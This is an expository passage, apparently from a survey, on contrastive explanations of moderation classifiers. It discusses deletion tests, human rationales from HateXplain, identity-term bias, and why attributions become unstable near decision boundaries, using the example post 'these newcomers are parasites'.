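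Jacovi and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a mask symbol as their placeholder, which RoBERTa had learned to fill in before it was trained to classify. That helps, but labelled training posts usually contain no masks. Muscato and colleagues also use a gentler version of the tests, which multiplies each word's embedding by one minus its attribution score instead of deleting the word, so no one has to decide how many words count as highlighted. But an embedding scaled to 40% does not correspond to any word, so the input is still unfamiliar.

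### Planting a cue with a known answer

Deletion tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows in advance which words the classifier used. Jacovi and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a cue in the training data. They again used pairs of sentences labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. In one version, the second sentence began with "Indeed," when the correct label was entailment and with "Though," otherwise. They masked the cue in 10% of the training examples to accustom the model to its absence. The resulting model labeled over 97% of new examples correctly when they contained the cue, compared with 90% for a model trained on the original sentences, so it had learned to use the cue.

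The planted word separated entailment from the other two labels, but could not separate contradiction from neutral. A good contrastive explanation should therefore pick the planted word when comparing entailment with either other label, and a different word when comparing contradiction with neutral. The explanations did this 98.45% of the time on a sample of 1,000 examples. The success rate was 96.9% when the planted word marked contradiction instead, and 96.1% when it marked neutral.

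This is good evidence that masking a word and comparing two labels can recover a cue that matters for one contrast and not another. Jacovi and colleagues did not report how often an ordinary attribution passed the same test, so we don't know how large the advantage is. The cue was also easy to find, because it was a single, perfectly reliable word that always came first. In the example post, two words have opposite effects that nearly cancel out. A moderation team could set a harder test by adding a harmless word to 70% of the training posts labelled "hate" and 30% of those labelled "offensive", then checking whether explanations of posts with small margins highlight it.

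### Does contrast bring explanations closer to people's reasons?

The philosophical case for contrastive explanations rests partly on the claim that people explain things this way. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested whether contrastive attributions agree better with human rationales than non-contrastive ones. They trained small, medium and large versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, all now old models. The four tasks were to classify film reviews and other sentences by sentiment, short biographies by medical occupation, and encyclopedia articles by type of animal.

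For 100 of the biographies, some annotators marked the words that showed why the text described the person as, say, a nurse, and others marked the words that showed why it described a nurse rather than a physician. The contrastive question led annotators to mark four words on average instead of eight. In a surgeon's biography, for example, they marked "medical degree" only when the question named no alternative. Physicians have medical degrees too, so the phrase doesn't distinguish a surgeon from a physician.

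The words themselves were otherwise much the same. Eberle and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the two groups of annotators ranged from 0.4 to 0.73, depending on the occupation, and agreement within each group was similar. The models' explanations agreed with the human rationales almost equally well whether or not either was contrastive. Over all the biographies, the scores for most combinations differed by at most 0.06.

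The models' own contrastive and ordinary explanations were also alike. On film reviews, which had only two labels, they agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99), as one would expect if evidence for a positive review is simply evidence against a negative one. With five occupations, the rank correlation between the two sets of word scores was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. In the individual mistakes that Jacovi and colleagues had examined in the entailment task, the ordinary explanation usually matched the contrastive one for one of the two foils, and they suspected that it might contain a hidden foil.

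These averages may understate how much contrast matters for borderline posts. Eberle and colleagues found that the two kinds of explanation differed more when the model's top two probabilities were closer. For RoBERTa, the correlation between the model's certainty and the similarity of the explanations was 0.6 to 0.73. This result doesn't show which kind of explanation agrees better with people in these close cases.

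Occupations also differ from moderation labels because a biography usually has a right answer. The closest to a borderline category was "physician". Dentists' biographies contained obvious words such as "dental", but half of the physicians' biographies contained neither "medical" nor "medicine". Annotators agreed least about physicians, and the best model also scored lowest on them, with an F1 score of 0.80 compared with 0.98 for dentists. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that datasets with more closely related labels could give different results, and hate speech and offensive language are probably harder to tell apart than nurses and physicians.

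### A test that favours the method

On images, contrast appears to make explanations much more faithful. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with a bird-species classifier in their reproduction of *Why Not Other Classes?*. They selected photographs whose runner-up species had a probability above 0.1, kept only the regions with positive scores, and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the top species had an average of 71.2% of the two species' combined probability. Keeping the regions chosen by an ordinary explanation raised this to 74.7%, while the weighted contrast raised it to 85.8%. The gap was wider when they explained the runner-up, whose share rose from 28.8% to 46.1% with the ordinary explanation and to 75.9% with the contrastive one.

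But Eriksson and colleagues point out that this result is expected, because weighted contrast is equivalent to following the gradient of the label's probability, and the test measures success by that same probability. An ordinary explanation follows the logit and does better when the logit is the measure. In their experiment, small pixel changes guided by the ordinary explanation raised the logit, while those guided by the weighted contrast raised the probability.

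The example post shows the same reversal. "Newcomers" ranked first in both deletion tests because the tests used the probability of hate. If they had used the hate logit, "parasites" would have ranked first, since deleting it lowers that logit by 1.6, compared with 1.2 for "newcomers".

The success measure still suits a reader who wants to know why the classifier chose hate over offensive, because that choice depends only on the difference between the two labels' scores. A good result shows that the method explains the choice with reasonable accuracy. It doesn't show that the ordinary explanation misrepresents the classifier, since that explanation is meant for a different question. Evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of measure has to come from other tests, such as those with planted cues.

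Using a contrastive explanation also made little difference when the classifier was confident. On photographs where the second most likely species had a probability below 0.1, the top species ended up with a probability of 0.981 with the ordinary explanation and 0.979 with the contrastive one. This fits what Eberle and colleagues found for text and suggests that confident predictions are a poor test of contrastive methods.

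### Explanations of toxicity classifiers

Most explanations of moderation classifiers concern a single decision, toxic or not. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared two popular explanation methods on a RoBERTa classifier trained on 20,000 examples from Civil Comments, a collection of readers' comments on news sites. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimates how much a word changes the output on average when it is added to different combinations of the other words. Integrated Gradients sums the gradients of the output along a path from a baseline input to the actual text.

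The classifier labeled 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but only 316 of those comments were toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have been correct on 92%. The classifier missed 120 of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones. Dhara and Sheth then looked at examples of each kind of error.

For some wrongly flagged comments, SHAP attributed the label mostly to a single swear word or political term that was not abusive in context. One was a sarcastic complaint that Hillary Clinton enjoys looking down on the "deplorable masses". Even though the word is a bad reason for the label, an explanation like this can be useful if it is faithful, because it shows a moderator that the classifier relied on the word without accounting for how the writer used it.

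The missed comments were harder to explain. They tended to be indirect, with insults phrased as rhetorical questions or hints, and the attributions were weak and spread over many words because the classifier had not picked up the insult. A moderator could take such an explanation as a sign that the comment is harmless, when it may only mean that the classifier missed the insult.

Dhara and Sheth conclude that SHAP gives short, readable explanations that focus on a few words, while Integrated Gradients takes in more context but is harder to read. For one harmless comment, Integrated Gradients gave its highest scores to "away", "war" and "to". Their comparison is weak evidence about faithfulness, because they judged the explanations by reading examples and did not use deletion tests. They also printed examples from different comments for the two methods. They chose confident predictions to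 study systematic errors, so their findings may not hold for borderline comments.

### Do explanations reveal reliance on identity terms?

Classifiers can learn to treat the mere mention of a group, such as "Muslim" or "Black", as a sign of toxicity. An explanation that exposed this would be valuable because it would not match the reasons people give. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of explanation methods on Civil Comments and a similar collection called Jigsaw. The models included BERT and Qwen3-4B, a small language model prompted to judge each comment.

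The researchers replaced the identity words in each comment with words for another group and measured how much the model's confidence in its original label changed. With the better explanation methods, the change was larger when the identity words had high scores. On comments about race, they split Qwen3-4B's predictions in half by the size of the gradient scores on identity words. The swap changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with higher scores and 0.09 points in the other half. For BERT, the best method was to erase the identity word and run the model again.

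Gradient methods that ignored whether a word raised or lowered the score did considerably better than those that tracked it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the direction of a word's effect. A moderator who asks why a post was labeled hate rather than offensive needs that direction, so gradient methods that are good at finding biased predictions may be less reliable as contrastive explanations. Erasure is a safer choice here because it keeps the direction.

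Wang and colleagues also found that explanations were a poor way to choose the fairest of several models. Swapping identity words in a separate set of comments and measuring the effect ranked the models more accurately and usually took less computing power. An explanation can alert a moderator to a suspicious prediction, but a platform choosing between classifiers should test them directly.

Contrastive explanations may still have a benefit that these experiments could not measure because they used only two labels. Jacovi and colleagues masked names and pronouns in biographies that their model had classified as those of paralegals. This lowered the share of "paralegal" by 10.5 percentage points when the foil was "attorney", but by only 0.02 points when it was "composer". Roughly 90% of the paralegals in the data were women, compared with 38% of the attorneys, and the model evidently used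 gender to separate two jobs with otherwise similar descriptions. An identity term in a post might likewise determine whether a classifier chooses "hate" or "offensive", and an explanation with "neither" as the foil would then fail to show the term's effect.

### Training a classifier to attend to human reasons

If a classifier's explanations do not match people's reasons, a developer can train it to bring them closer. This requires posts with human rationales, and the usual source in English is HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three annotators each gave every post one of three labels, and those who chose "hate speech" or "offensive" also marked the words that supported their choice.

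The annotators often disagreed. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales. Agreement was higher in HateBRXplain, a collection of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, at 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for rationales. But the two experts who annotated those comments only had to decide whether each one was offensive, not whether it was offensive language or hate speech.

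In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used HateXplain to train BERT's attention. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, and attention weights determine how much each word contributes when a layer updates the lists for the other words. BERT computes 144 sets of these weights, and they trained one set to concentrate on the words that at least half of the annotators who gave rationales had marked. They used the words with the most attention as the explanation.

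They compared the result with plain BERT and with an earlier model that also learned from human rationales. For the earlier model, they reported explanations from both attention and LIME, which works from altered copies of a post. The overlap score in the table is an F1 score that counts a match when more than half of the words marked by either side were marked by both.

| Model | Explanation | Overlap with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
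|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | Attention | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT with earlier rationale training | Attention | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT with earlier rationale training | LIME | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BERT trained by Eilertsen and colleagues | Attention | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Plausibility improved a great deal by this measure. About 94% of the words the new model highlighted were also in the human rationales, though it highlighted only 58% of the words in those rationales. The improvement was less clear on a measure that ranks all the words by score without a cut-off, where the new model scored 0.753 and plain BERT 0.778. Accuracy hardly changed.

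Eilertsen and colleagues describe the new explanations as more faithful, but the evidence is mixed because sufficiency improved while comprehensiveness fell slightly. The highlighted words are enough for the classifier to reach its decision, but it can still find support for that decision in the rest of the post. This is understandable, since training one set of attention weights leaves the classifier free to use other information through the remaining 143. The table also shows that explanations can score well on comprehensiveness and still differ greatly from what people would cite. The LIME explanations had the highest comprehensiveness of all the methods compared and the lowest overlap with human rationales.

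This kind of training may even make an explanation less informative. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT to give less attention to identity words, attention became a much worse guide to which of its predictions were biased, although erasing words still worked. A developer who trains a model's attention to look reasonable should therefore check it with a method that was not used in the training.

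Human rationales can also lead a classifier to treat a group's name as evidence of hate, because people often mark the name of the targeted group as a reason for calling a post hateful. The new model was somewhat worse than plain BERT at separating toxic from normal posts that mention identity groups, scoring 0.714 compared with BERT's 0.762 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But it was better at separating toxic posts that mention these groups from normal posts that mention no group, scoring 0.835 compared with 0.757.

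### When annotators give different reasons

The overlap scores treat the words most annotators marked as the correct answer, which is a strong assumption on HateXplain. Muscato and colleagues found that only about 35% of the words marked by either of two annotators were marked by both. The majority rule also mixes reasons for different labels. If two annotators call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the third person's words still count towards the rationale for hate. If one of the three calls the post normal and marks nothing, a word marked by only one of the other two can enter the "majority" rationale.

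Muscato and colleagues retrained the model of Eilertsen and colleagues on averages of all the annotators' labels and rationales. A post with two votes for hate and one for offensive then had a target of 0.67 and 0.33, and each word had a value that reflected how many people had marked it. They tried several formulas for penalizing mistakes during training, and the results varied with the formula:

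| Measure on HateXplain | Majority answers | All answers, soft loss | All answers, KL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.684 |
| Distance from the annotators' votes (lower is better) | 0.180 | 0.118 | 0.120 |
| Word-by-word match with the majority rationale (F1) | 0.651 | 0.474 | 0.681 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.417 | 0.332 | 0.406 |

The clearest gain was in the label probabilities, which came about a third closer to the annotators' votes, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. This matters for borderline posts because training on majority answers doesn't make a classifier less confident when the vote was two to one. The match with the majority rationale fell sharply with one formula and rose slightly with the other, and comprehensiveness fell with both.

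Muscato and colleagues conclude that keeping all the answers generally improves both classification and explanations. On HateXplain, their evidence is stronger for classification than for explanations. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also found no significant difference on this dataset between scores that allow for disagreement and scores that assume one right answer, but they compared only about ten models.

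One of their examples shows what the majority rationale leaves out. The post attacked supporters of illegal immigration and Muslim refugees as "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators called it hate speech and one called it offensive. All three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", so annotators cited the same words for different labels. Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked "idiot", so the majority rationale omits it. Both annotators who chose "hate speech" marked "illegal", but the third did not.

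The model trained on majority answers highlighted exactly the six words in the majority rationale and labelled the post hate speech. The model trained on all the answers highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked, but it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and hate speech 0.3, nearly the reverse of the vote.

People also disagree about the quality of finished explanations. Muscato and colleagues showed five people 40 posts with the model's label and highlighted words, and agreement among their ratings was low. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale. Participants also rated how faithful the explanations were, but they could only guess because they could not remove words and rerun the model.

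### Does a borderline post have one correct rationale?

Which words a classifier used has a definite answer only after someone has chosen a foil and a way of removing words. Deleting "newcomers" from the example post measurably affects the classifier's choice between hate and offensive, whether or not people consider that word a good reason. With a different foil, the most important word is "parasites", and that answer is equally correct.

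Whether the highlighted words match what people would cite depends on why the post is borderline. If only the classifier's scores are close, as they were for the antisemitic tweet in Davidson and colleagues' data, readers may agree on both the label and the reason. An explanation that misses the antisemitism in such a tweet is implausible. If the post meets two overlapping definitions, it can have a different rationale for each. If people disagree about the label, there is usually no single correct rationale, and a majority vote on each word can produce a combination of words that nobody chose.

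Someone who thinks the example post is about immigrants might label it hate and mark "newcomers" and "parasites", while someone who thinks it is about new forum members might label it offensive and mark only "parasites". A contrastive explanation that highlights "newcomers" doesn't fully match either rationale, which would lower its score on the usual overlap measure, even though "newcomers" is the word the two readers disagree about. A better test would compare contrastive explanations with the difference between the two groups' rationales. HateXplain already contains posts on which annotators split between hate and offensive, so researchers could run this test without collecting new data.

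## Why do explanations become unstable near a decision boundary?

The example post, "these newcomers are parasites", has a margin of only 0.1 for hate over offensive, so almost any edit could reverse the decision. The explanation may be less fragile than the decision. Several things can go wrong near a boundary, and some are faults of the classifier or the computer rather than the explanation.

### Large scores that nearly cancel

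When the word scores add up to the margin, a margin near zero can arise in two ways. Either no word had much effect, or words with strong effects pulled in opposite directions. The example post is of the second kind when the foil is "offensive", but not when the foil is "neither":

| Contrast | Scores in favour | Scores against | Total size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate rather than offensive | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
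| Hate rather than neither | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Suppose a small edit changes every score by up to 5%. The margin over "offensive" could then move by up to 0.105, which is enough to reverse the decision. The margin over "neither" could move by up to 0.185 and would still be above 3.1. In general,

largest relative change in the margin = relative change in the scores × (total size / margin)

The ratio in brackets is 21 for the first contrast and about 1.1 for the second. The same post is therefore borderline against one foil and clear against another, so anyone warning about fragility has to say which contrast they mean.

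Cancellation can also make stable scores look unstable. If a tool displayed each score as a share of the margin, "newcomers" would get 1,100% and "parasites" −1,000%. If the score for "newcomers" then fell by less than 5%, from 1.1 to 1.05, and the other score stayed the same, the margin would halve and the shares would become 2,100% and −2,000%. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the scores by the largest one instead of by the total.

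With integrated gradients, the scores add up to the post's margin minus the baseline input's margin. A blank baseline might have a margin of −0.8, because offensive posts were more common than hateful ones in the training data. The scores for the example post, whose margin is 0.1, would then add up to 0.9, and a reader who saw only the scores might think the decision was fairly clear. The explanation should therefore include both margins.

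Strong opposing scores also occur when a model's preference is clear. In one of Tan and colleagues' cases, a small Qwen3 model should have written an opening pair of angle brackets but wrote "First", with a logit difference of 5.25. Partway through the network, the score supporting the brackets jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and briefly exceeded the score supporting "First", which regained the lead in later layers. A near tie differs in that little remains after the opposing scores cancel. Exactly on the boundary, the evidence for the label equals the evidence against it, so listing only the words in favour would omit half of the explanation.

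### When fact and foil change places

Suppose the author had written "leeches" instead of "parasites", and the classifier gives "leeches" a score of 1.5 for hate and 2.7 for offensive. The two versions of the post compare as follows:

| | "these newcomers are parasites" | "these newcomers are leeches" |
|---|---|---|
| Hate logit | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Offensive logit | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Decision | Hate | Offensive |
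| "newcomers", hate minus offensive | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| The insult, hate minus offensive | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Main reason for the decision | "newcomers" | "leeches" |

The main reason changed from one word to the other, although one score stayed the same and the other changed by only 0.2. It changed because the two authors are asking opposite questions, and reversing the question reverses the sign of every score. The first author wants to know why the post was classified as hate rather than offensive, and the second wants to know why it was classified as offensive rather than hate.

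A careless tester would count this as a complete breakdown in stability. Subtracting the foil's scores from the fact's in each case moves "newcomers" from +1.1 to −1.1 and the insult from −1.0 to +1.2, a total change of 4.4. The total change is only 0.2 if the tester always subtracts the "offensive" scores from the "hate" scores.

The same choice affects unidirectionality, a measure that *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) proposes for comparing explanations of similar inputs. It is 1 if every feature keeps the same sign in all the explanations, and 0 if each feature is positive in half of them and negative in the other half. For "newcomers" and the insult in the two posts, unidirectionality is 0 when the order of subtraction follows the decision and 1 when the order is fixed.

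A platform could avoid the apparent reversal by always showing the scores in the same order. Both users would then learn that "newcomers" pulled the post towards hate, that the insult pulled it towards offensive, and that the two were almost equally strong. They would still have reason to complain, because no sensible policy deletes a post that says "parasites" but only adds a warning if it says "leeches". But the fault lies with the classifier and with a rule that turns a difference of 0.1 into a different penalty, and an explanation that hid the switch would be less faithful.

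An explanation is truly unstable when it changes even though the outcome and the question stay the same. For example, suppose that replacing "these" with "those" leaves the label and the margin of 0.1 unchanged, but the score for "newcomers" falls to −0.5 and the score for "parasites" rises to +0.6.

### Slopes that change abruptly

Gradient methods can produce this kind of instability because they depend on the gradient, the model's slope at the post. In a logistic regression, the slope of the margin is the same for every input. But many neural networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Such a network is made of linear pieces, and its slope jumps wherever two pieces meet. BERT uses a smoothed version of these units, so its slope can change quickly but does not jump.

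As an example, let *n* and *p* stand for how strongly a model registers "newcomers" and "parasites". Both are 1 in the original post. Suppose that

margin = 1.1*n* − *p* + 3 × max(0, *p* − 1.02)

The last term is a unit that switches on when *p* exceeds 1.02. It is off for the original post, so gradient × input gives "newcomers" 1.1 and "parasites" −1.0, as before. If a slight rewording raises *p* to 1.04, the margin rises only from 0.10 to 0.12, but the slope for *p* changes from −1 to +2. The score for "parasites" therefore goes from −1.0 to about +2.1, which makes a word that counted against the decision the main reason for it.

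The scores from other methods barely change after the same edit. Erasing "parasites" raises the margin to 1.1 in both cases, so its erasure score changes only from −1.0 to −0.98. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same two scores, because it averages the slope along the whole path and the new slope applies only to the last 2% of it. A developer who sees a gradient explanation change sharply after a trivial edit should therefore check whether the erasure scores changed too.

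This example doesn't require a small margin, since a model can have a bend anywhere. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, explain how bends relate to the boundary. In a linear model with two classes, the boundary is flat, and the gradient points straight across it from every input. In a patchwork model, the boundary consists of flat segments that meet at angles. If the nearest segment lies in the same linear piece as the input, the gradient points straight across that segment. Otherwise, the gradient may point across an extension of some other segment, where the model has no boundary.

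Wang and his co-authors also prove a limit on this error:

difference between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the nearest boundary point ≤ λ × distance to that point

Here λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes around the input. The limit shrinks as the input gets closer to the boundary, so if the model is smooth, the gradient becomes a better guide to what would change the decision. Closeness to a boundary alone therefore does not make a gradient explanation unreliable, but a large λ can. Where the gradient jumps, no finite λ exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

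Developers can make a model smoother with robust training, which exposes it to inputs that an algorithm has slightly altered to fool it. Wang and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of an image classifier on 1,500 photographs. Finding the exact nearest boundary point is computationally infeasible for large networks, so they ran several attack algorithms and used the closest point that any of them found. The average difference between the gradient at the photograph and the gradient at that point was 8.48 for the standard model and 0.41 for the most successful robust one. Part of this drop may reflect smaller gradients in the robust model, because the measure does not adjust for their overall size. They also used the gradient of the predicted class's score, but the direction of a boundary between two labels depends on the difference between their scores.

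For models without robust training, Wang and colleagues propose using the nearest boundary point as the baseline for integrated gradients. If a developer applied this to the margin rather than to one label's score, the margin at the baseline would be zero, so the word scores would add up to the post's margin. On photographs with a box drawn around the main object, the method raised the share of positive scores inside the box from 0.51 to 0.87 for the standard model. But using only the gradient at the boundary point gave a share of 0.50, no better than the ordinary gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single boundary segment may be too little to capture the relevant features.

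The idea would need two changes to suit moderation. The nearest boundary determines the foil, so an author who wants to know why a post was classified as hate rather than harmless might get an explanation of why it was hate rather than offensive. A developer would have to restrict the search to the boundary with the class the author asked about. Unlike photographs, posts are made of words, and a point halfway between the embeddings of "parasites" and "people" does not correspond to any word, so the nearest boundary point may not correspond to any post someone could write.

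### Explanations fitted to altered copies

LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of the input instead of using the model's slope, and it gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A setting called the kernel width determines how quickly this weight falls with distance from the original. A wider kernel makes LIME describe the classifier's behaviour over a larger region around the input.

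Dhurandhar and colleagues demonstrate the effect on an invented classifier with two features, only one of which matters. Inputs with middling values of that feature belong to class 1, and those with higher or lower values belong to class 0. LIME's explanation for an input well inside class 0 was much the same with kernel widths of 1 and 2, but for two inputs near the edges of class 1, the relevant feature's score differed considerably between the widths.

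Near a boundary, the slope LIME reports can depend heavily on the size of the neighbourhood it samples. Suppose the probability of a label climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature increases by one unit, and is flat on either side. An input halfway up the climb is exactly on the boundary. If LIME fits a line to copies within half a unit of this input, the slope is 1. If it gives equal weight to all copies within two units, many of them lie on the flat parts and the slope falls to about 0.37. Each slope is correct for its own neighbourhood. For an input ten units away, the slope is zero with either setting, so the explanation is stable but contains no information.

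For text, LIME usually makes its copies by deleting words, and the width determines how much weight copies with many deletions get. This need not make the explanation unstable, even for a post close to getting another label. In the table below, the narrow fit uses only the original post, a copy without "newcomers" and a copy without "parasites". The wide fit adds a copy without either word and weights all four texts equally. The first classifier is the one from earlier sections. The second adds 1.0 to the hate logit only when both words appear, but each word's own contribution is 0.5 lower than in the first. Both classifiers therefore give the complete post the same logits.

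| Classifier | Word | Effect on p(hate), narrow fit | Effect on p(hate), wide fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words act separately | newcomers | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| Words act separately | parasites | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Extra score for the pair | newcomers | +0.34 | +0.22 |
| Extra score for the pair | parasites | +0.09 | −0.02 |

The width hardly matters with the first classifier. With the second, "parasites" supports the hate label in the narrow fit and counts slightly against it in the wide one. Since the margin is 0.1 in both cases, the difference comes from how the classifier combines the words. Such combinations are probably common in moderation, where an insult is often hateful only because of the group it refers to.

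Dhurandhar and colleagues' own method, LINEX, is meant to remove such disagreements. In its basic form, it draws two random samples from the altered copies and compares each feature's scores from the two samples. If the scores have opposite signs, the feature gets zero. If the signs match, it gets the smaller score. Applied to the two fits of the second classifier, this rule would give "newcomers" +0.22 and "parasites" zero.

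LINEX's caution can make it miss important features in the cases where someone is most likely to want an explanation. Dhurandhar and colleagues show six pictures of clothing that appear to be near class boundaries. When they blanked out the 15% of pixels that a rival method, MeLIME, ranked highest, the classifier changed its label in all six, for example from "sneaker" to "sandal". Blanking out the pixels that LINEX ranked highest changed none of the labels. They say such failures are rare, and LINEX did better than MeLIME over the whole set of pictures. But when a moderator asks what tipped a close decision, the answer may be a feature that LINEX left out because its effect varies.

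The evidence that LINEX helps is also much weaker for text. On measurements of 150 iris flowers, the average difference between explanations of similar flowers was 0.044 with LINEX, compared with 0.319 with LIME. The only text in the comparison was film reviews, which the classifier labelled positive or negative. MeLIME already scored 0.999 out of 1 for unidirectionality on these reviews, so there was almost nothing to improve. LINEX also matched the classifier's probabilities less closely, with an average error of 0.053 compared with 0.029 for MeLIME. The two methods still disagreed about individual reviews. For "spare yet audacious", MeLIME ranked "spare" highest and LINEX ranked "audacious" highest. The classifier was a simple word-counting model, and a modern language model may behave differently.

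### Is the problem closeness or complexity?

LIME can also give different explanations of the same input with the same settings, because it chooses its altered copies at random. In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) ran LIME many times on each input, and did the same with KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling. They measured how much the ranking of features varied between runs, using medical records with eight features for predicting diabetes and an artificial dataset with 100 features.

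Madaan and colleagues found that the explanations of many inputs hardly varied between runs of LIME. They also compared each input with the nearest point on the decision boundary, and in about 94% of cases the explanation varied less at the input than at the boundary point. This supports the idea that explanations are less reliable near a boundary. But they found that a leading cause of high variability was the presence of several boundary points at similar distances from the input. The boundary usually runs in a different direction at each of these points. One run of LIME may sample more altered copies of the input around one point and the next run more around another, so the fitted lines differ.

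Madaan and colleagues turned this finding into a rule that an input should have a stable explanation if its second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% farther away than the nearest. On average across both datasets and both methods, 89.2% of the inputs the rule picked out were stable, and it picked out 95.1% of all stable inputs. However, the definition of "stable" was rather flexible, because they set the limit on variability after seeing its distribution, and the limit was ten times as high for the artificial data as for the medical records.

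The rule suggests a risk for classifiers with three or more labels, though Madaan and colleagues tested only two. A post might be equally close to "offensive" and "neither". An explanation of the probability of hate would then mix two contrasts, and repeated runs might emphasize different ones. Explaining each contrast separately would remove that source of variation.

For very short posts, a developer can eliminate the random variation by testing every possible version. Deleting words from the four-word example can produce only 16 versions, including the original and a blank. A post of 20 words has more than a million, so LIME has to sample. Running LIME several times and reporting how often each word ranks first would at least show a moderator whether the explanation depends on chance.

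*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) separates this sampling error from uncertainty that comes from the shape of the boundary. The paper illustrates the second kind with two patients who have similar cholesterol levels and salt intake and receive the same diagnosis from a model. Because the boundary near them is jagged, the main reason for the diagnosis is cholesterol for one patient and salt for the other. Repeating the calculation would not reveal this instability, because each patient's explanation would be the same every time.

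Their method, GPEC, estimates how much the explanation of one input reveals about the explanation of another. It first collects points on the decision boundary, then measures the shortest route between them along the boundary. Where the boundary winds, the route is longer, and GPEC treats explanations on either side of the bends as less informative about each other. An explanation's estimated uncertainty is high when the explanations already computed for nearby inputs reveal little about it. GPEC can add the sampling error of a method such as LIME to this estimate.

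On an artificial dataset whose decision boundary oscillates in the middle and straightens towards the sides, GPEC estimated that explanations were most uncertain in the middle. Uncertainty was lower beside the straighter parts, even for inputs close to the boundary. Three earlier methods gave nearly the same estimate everywhere. Hill and colleagues then simplified several classifiers by penalizing complexity during training. The strongest penalty reduced average uncertainty from 2.665 to 0.250 for a credit risk model, but only from 0.029 to 0.028 for a classifier of small colour photographs.

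These results show that GPEC usually responds to the complexity of the boundary, as it was designed to. A harder test would be whether the explanations it marks as uncertain are more often wrong. Hill and colleagues worked with tables of numbers and with images. Applying GPEC to posts would require a way to find points on a text classifier's boundary and measure the distances between them.

Both studies nevertheless suggest that an explanation's stability depends on the shape and number of nearby boundaries as well as on the post's margin. A post close to one straight stretch of boundary may have a reliable explanation, because the same few words would decide how every similar post is classified. A post with the same margin is more likely to get a different explanation after a harmless edit if it lies near several boundaries or a winding one.

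### Rounding errors larger than the margin

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, and platforms often reduce the precision further to save memory and time. The resulting rounding errors are harmless when the margin is large. According to Tan and colleagues, using 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit decimals can change logits by up to about 0.5. If the example post's margin changed by up to that much, it could fall anywhere between −0.4 and 0.6. One copy of the classifier might then label the post hate while a nominally identical copy labels it offensive.

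A platform may not compute explanations on the same copy of the model that made the decision. It might use a compressed copy to screen millions of posts and a more precise one to explain the few decisions that people appeal. When two labels are nearly tied, the second copy might assign the other label, and its explanation would justify a decision that the platform never made. The system should check that both copies assigned the same label before it sends an explanation.

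An error could reverse the decision without changing the sign of any word's score. If rounding lowered the score for "newcomers" from 1.1 to 0.8 and left "parasites" at −1.0, the label would change to offensive, but each word would still count toward the same label as before. Whether this usually happens is an open question. Tan and colleagues' experiment cannot answer it because they left out every case in which the two logits differed by 1 or less.

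They also chose this cutoff because they wanted to explain only clear preferences, and a logit difference of 1 makes the chosen token about 2.7 times as probable as the alternative. For the example post, the ratio is 1.1. The cutoff removed 13.3% of the failures in mathematics, 1.9% in following instructions and none in coding or using software tools. They excluded far more failures because they could not find a suitable foil, which is the main reason fewer than half of the failures on each benchmark yielded a usable pair.

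Even with these clear preferences, the explanations Tan and colleagues read did not always reveal what had gone wrong. The word scores were enough to explain most failures in coding, following instructions and using tools, where the model had usually given too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. In mathematics, a substantial share of the errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers. These judgements were partly subjective. Two annotators at first agreed on only 47% to 71% of the cases, depending on the benchmark, and reached 88% agreement on coding cases after discussing their definitions.

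Two smaller experiments were more encouraging. In 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring tokens always stopped the model from preferring its mistake, with an average of 1.7 tokens masked. When tokens were ranked by a plain gradient instead, the average was 3.7, and masking did not always work. In 12 failures, the researchers tried other plausible foils, and on average about 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. The choice of foil may therefore matter less in a long prompt than in a four-word post, though 12 cases are too few to be sure.

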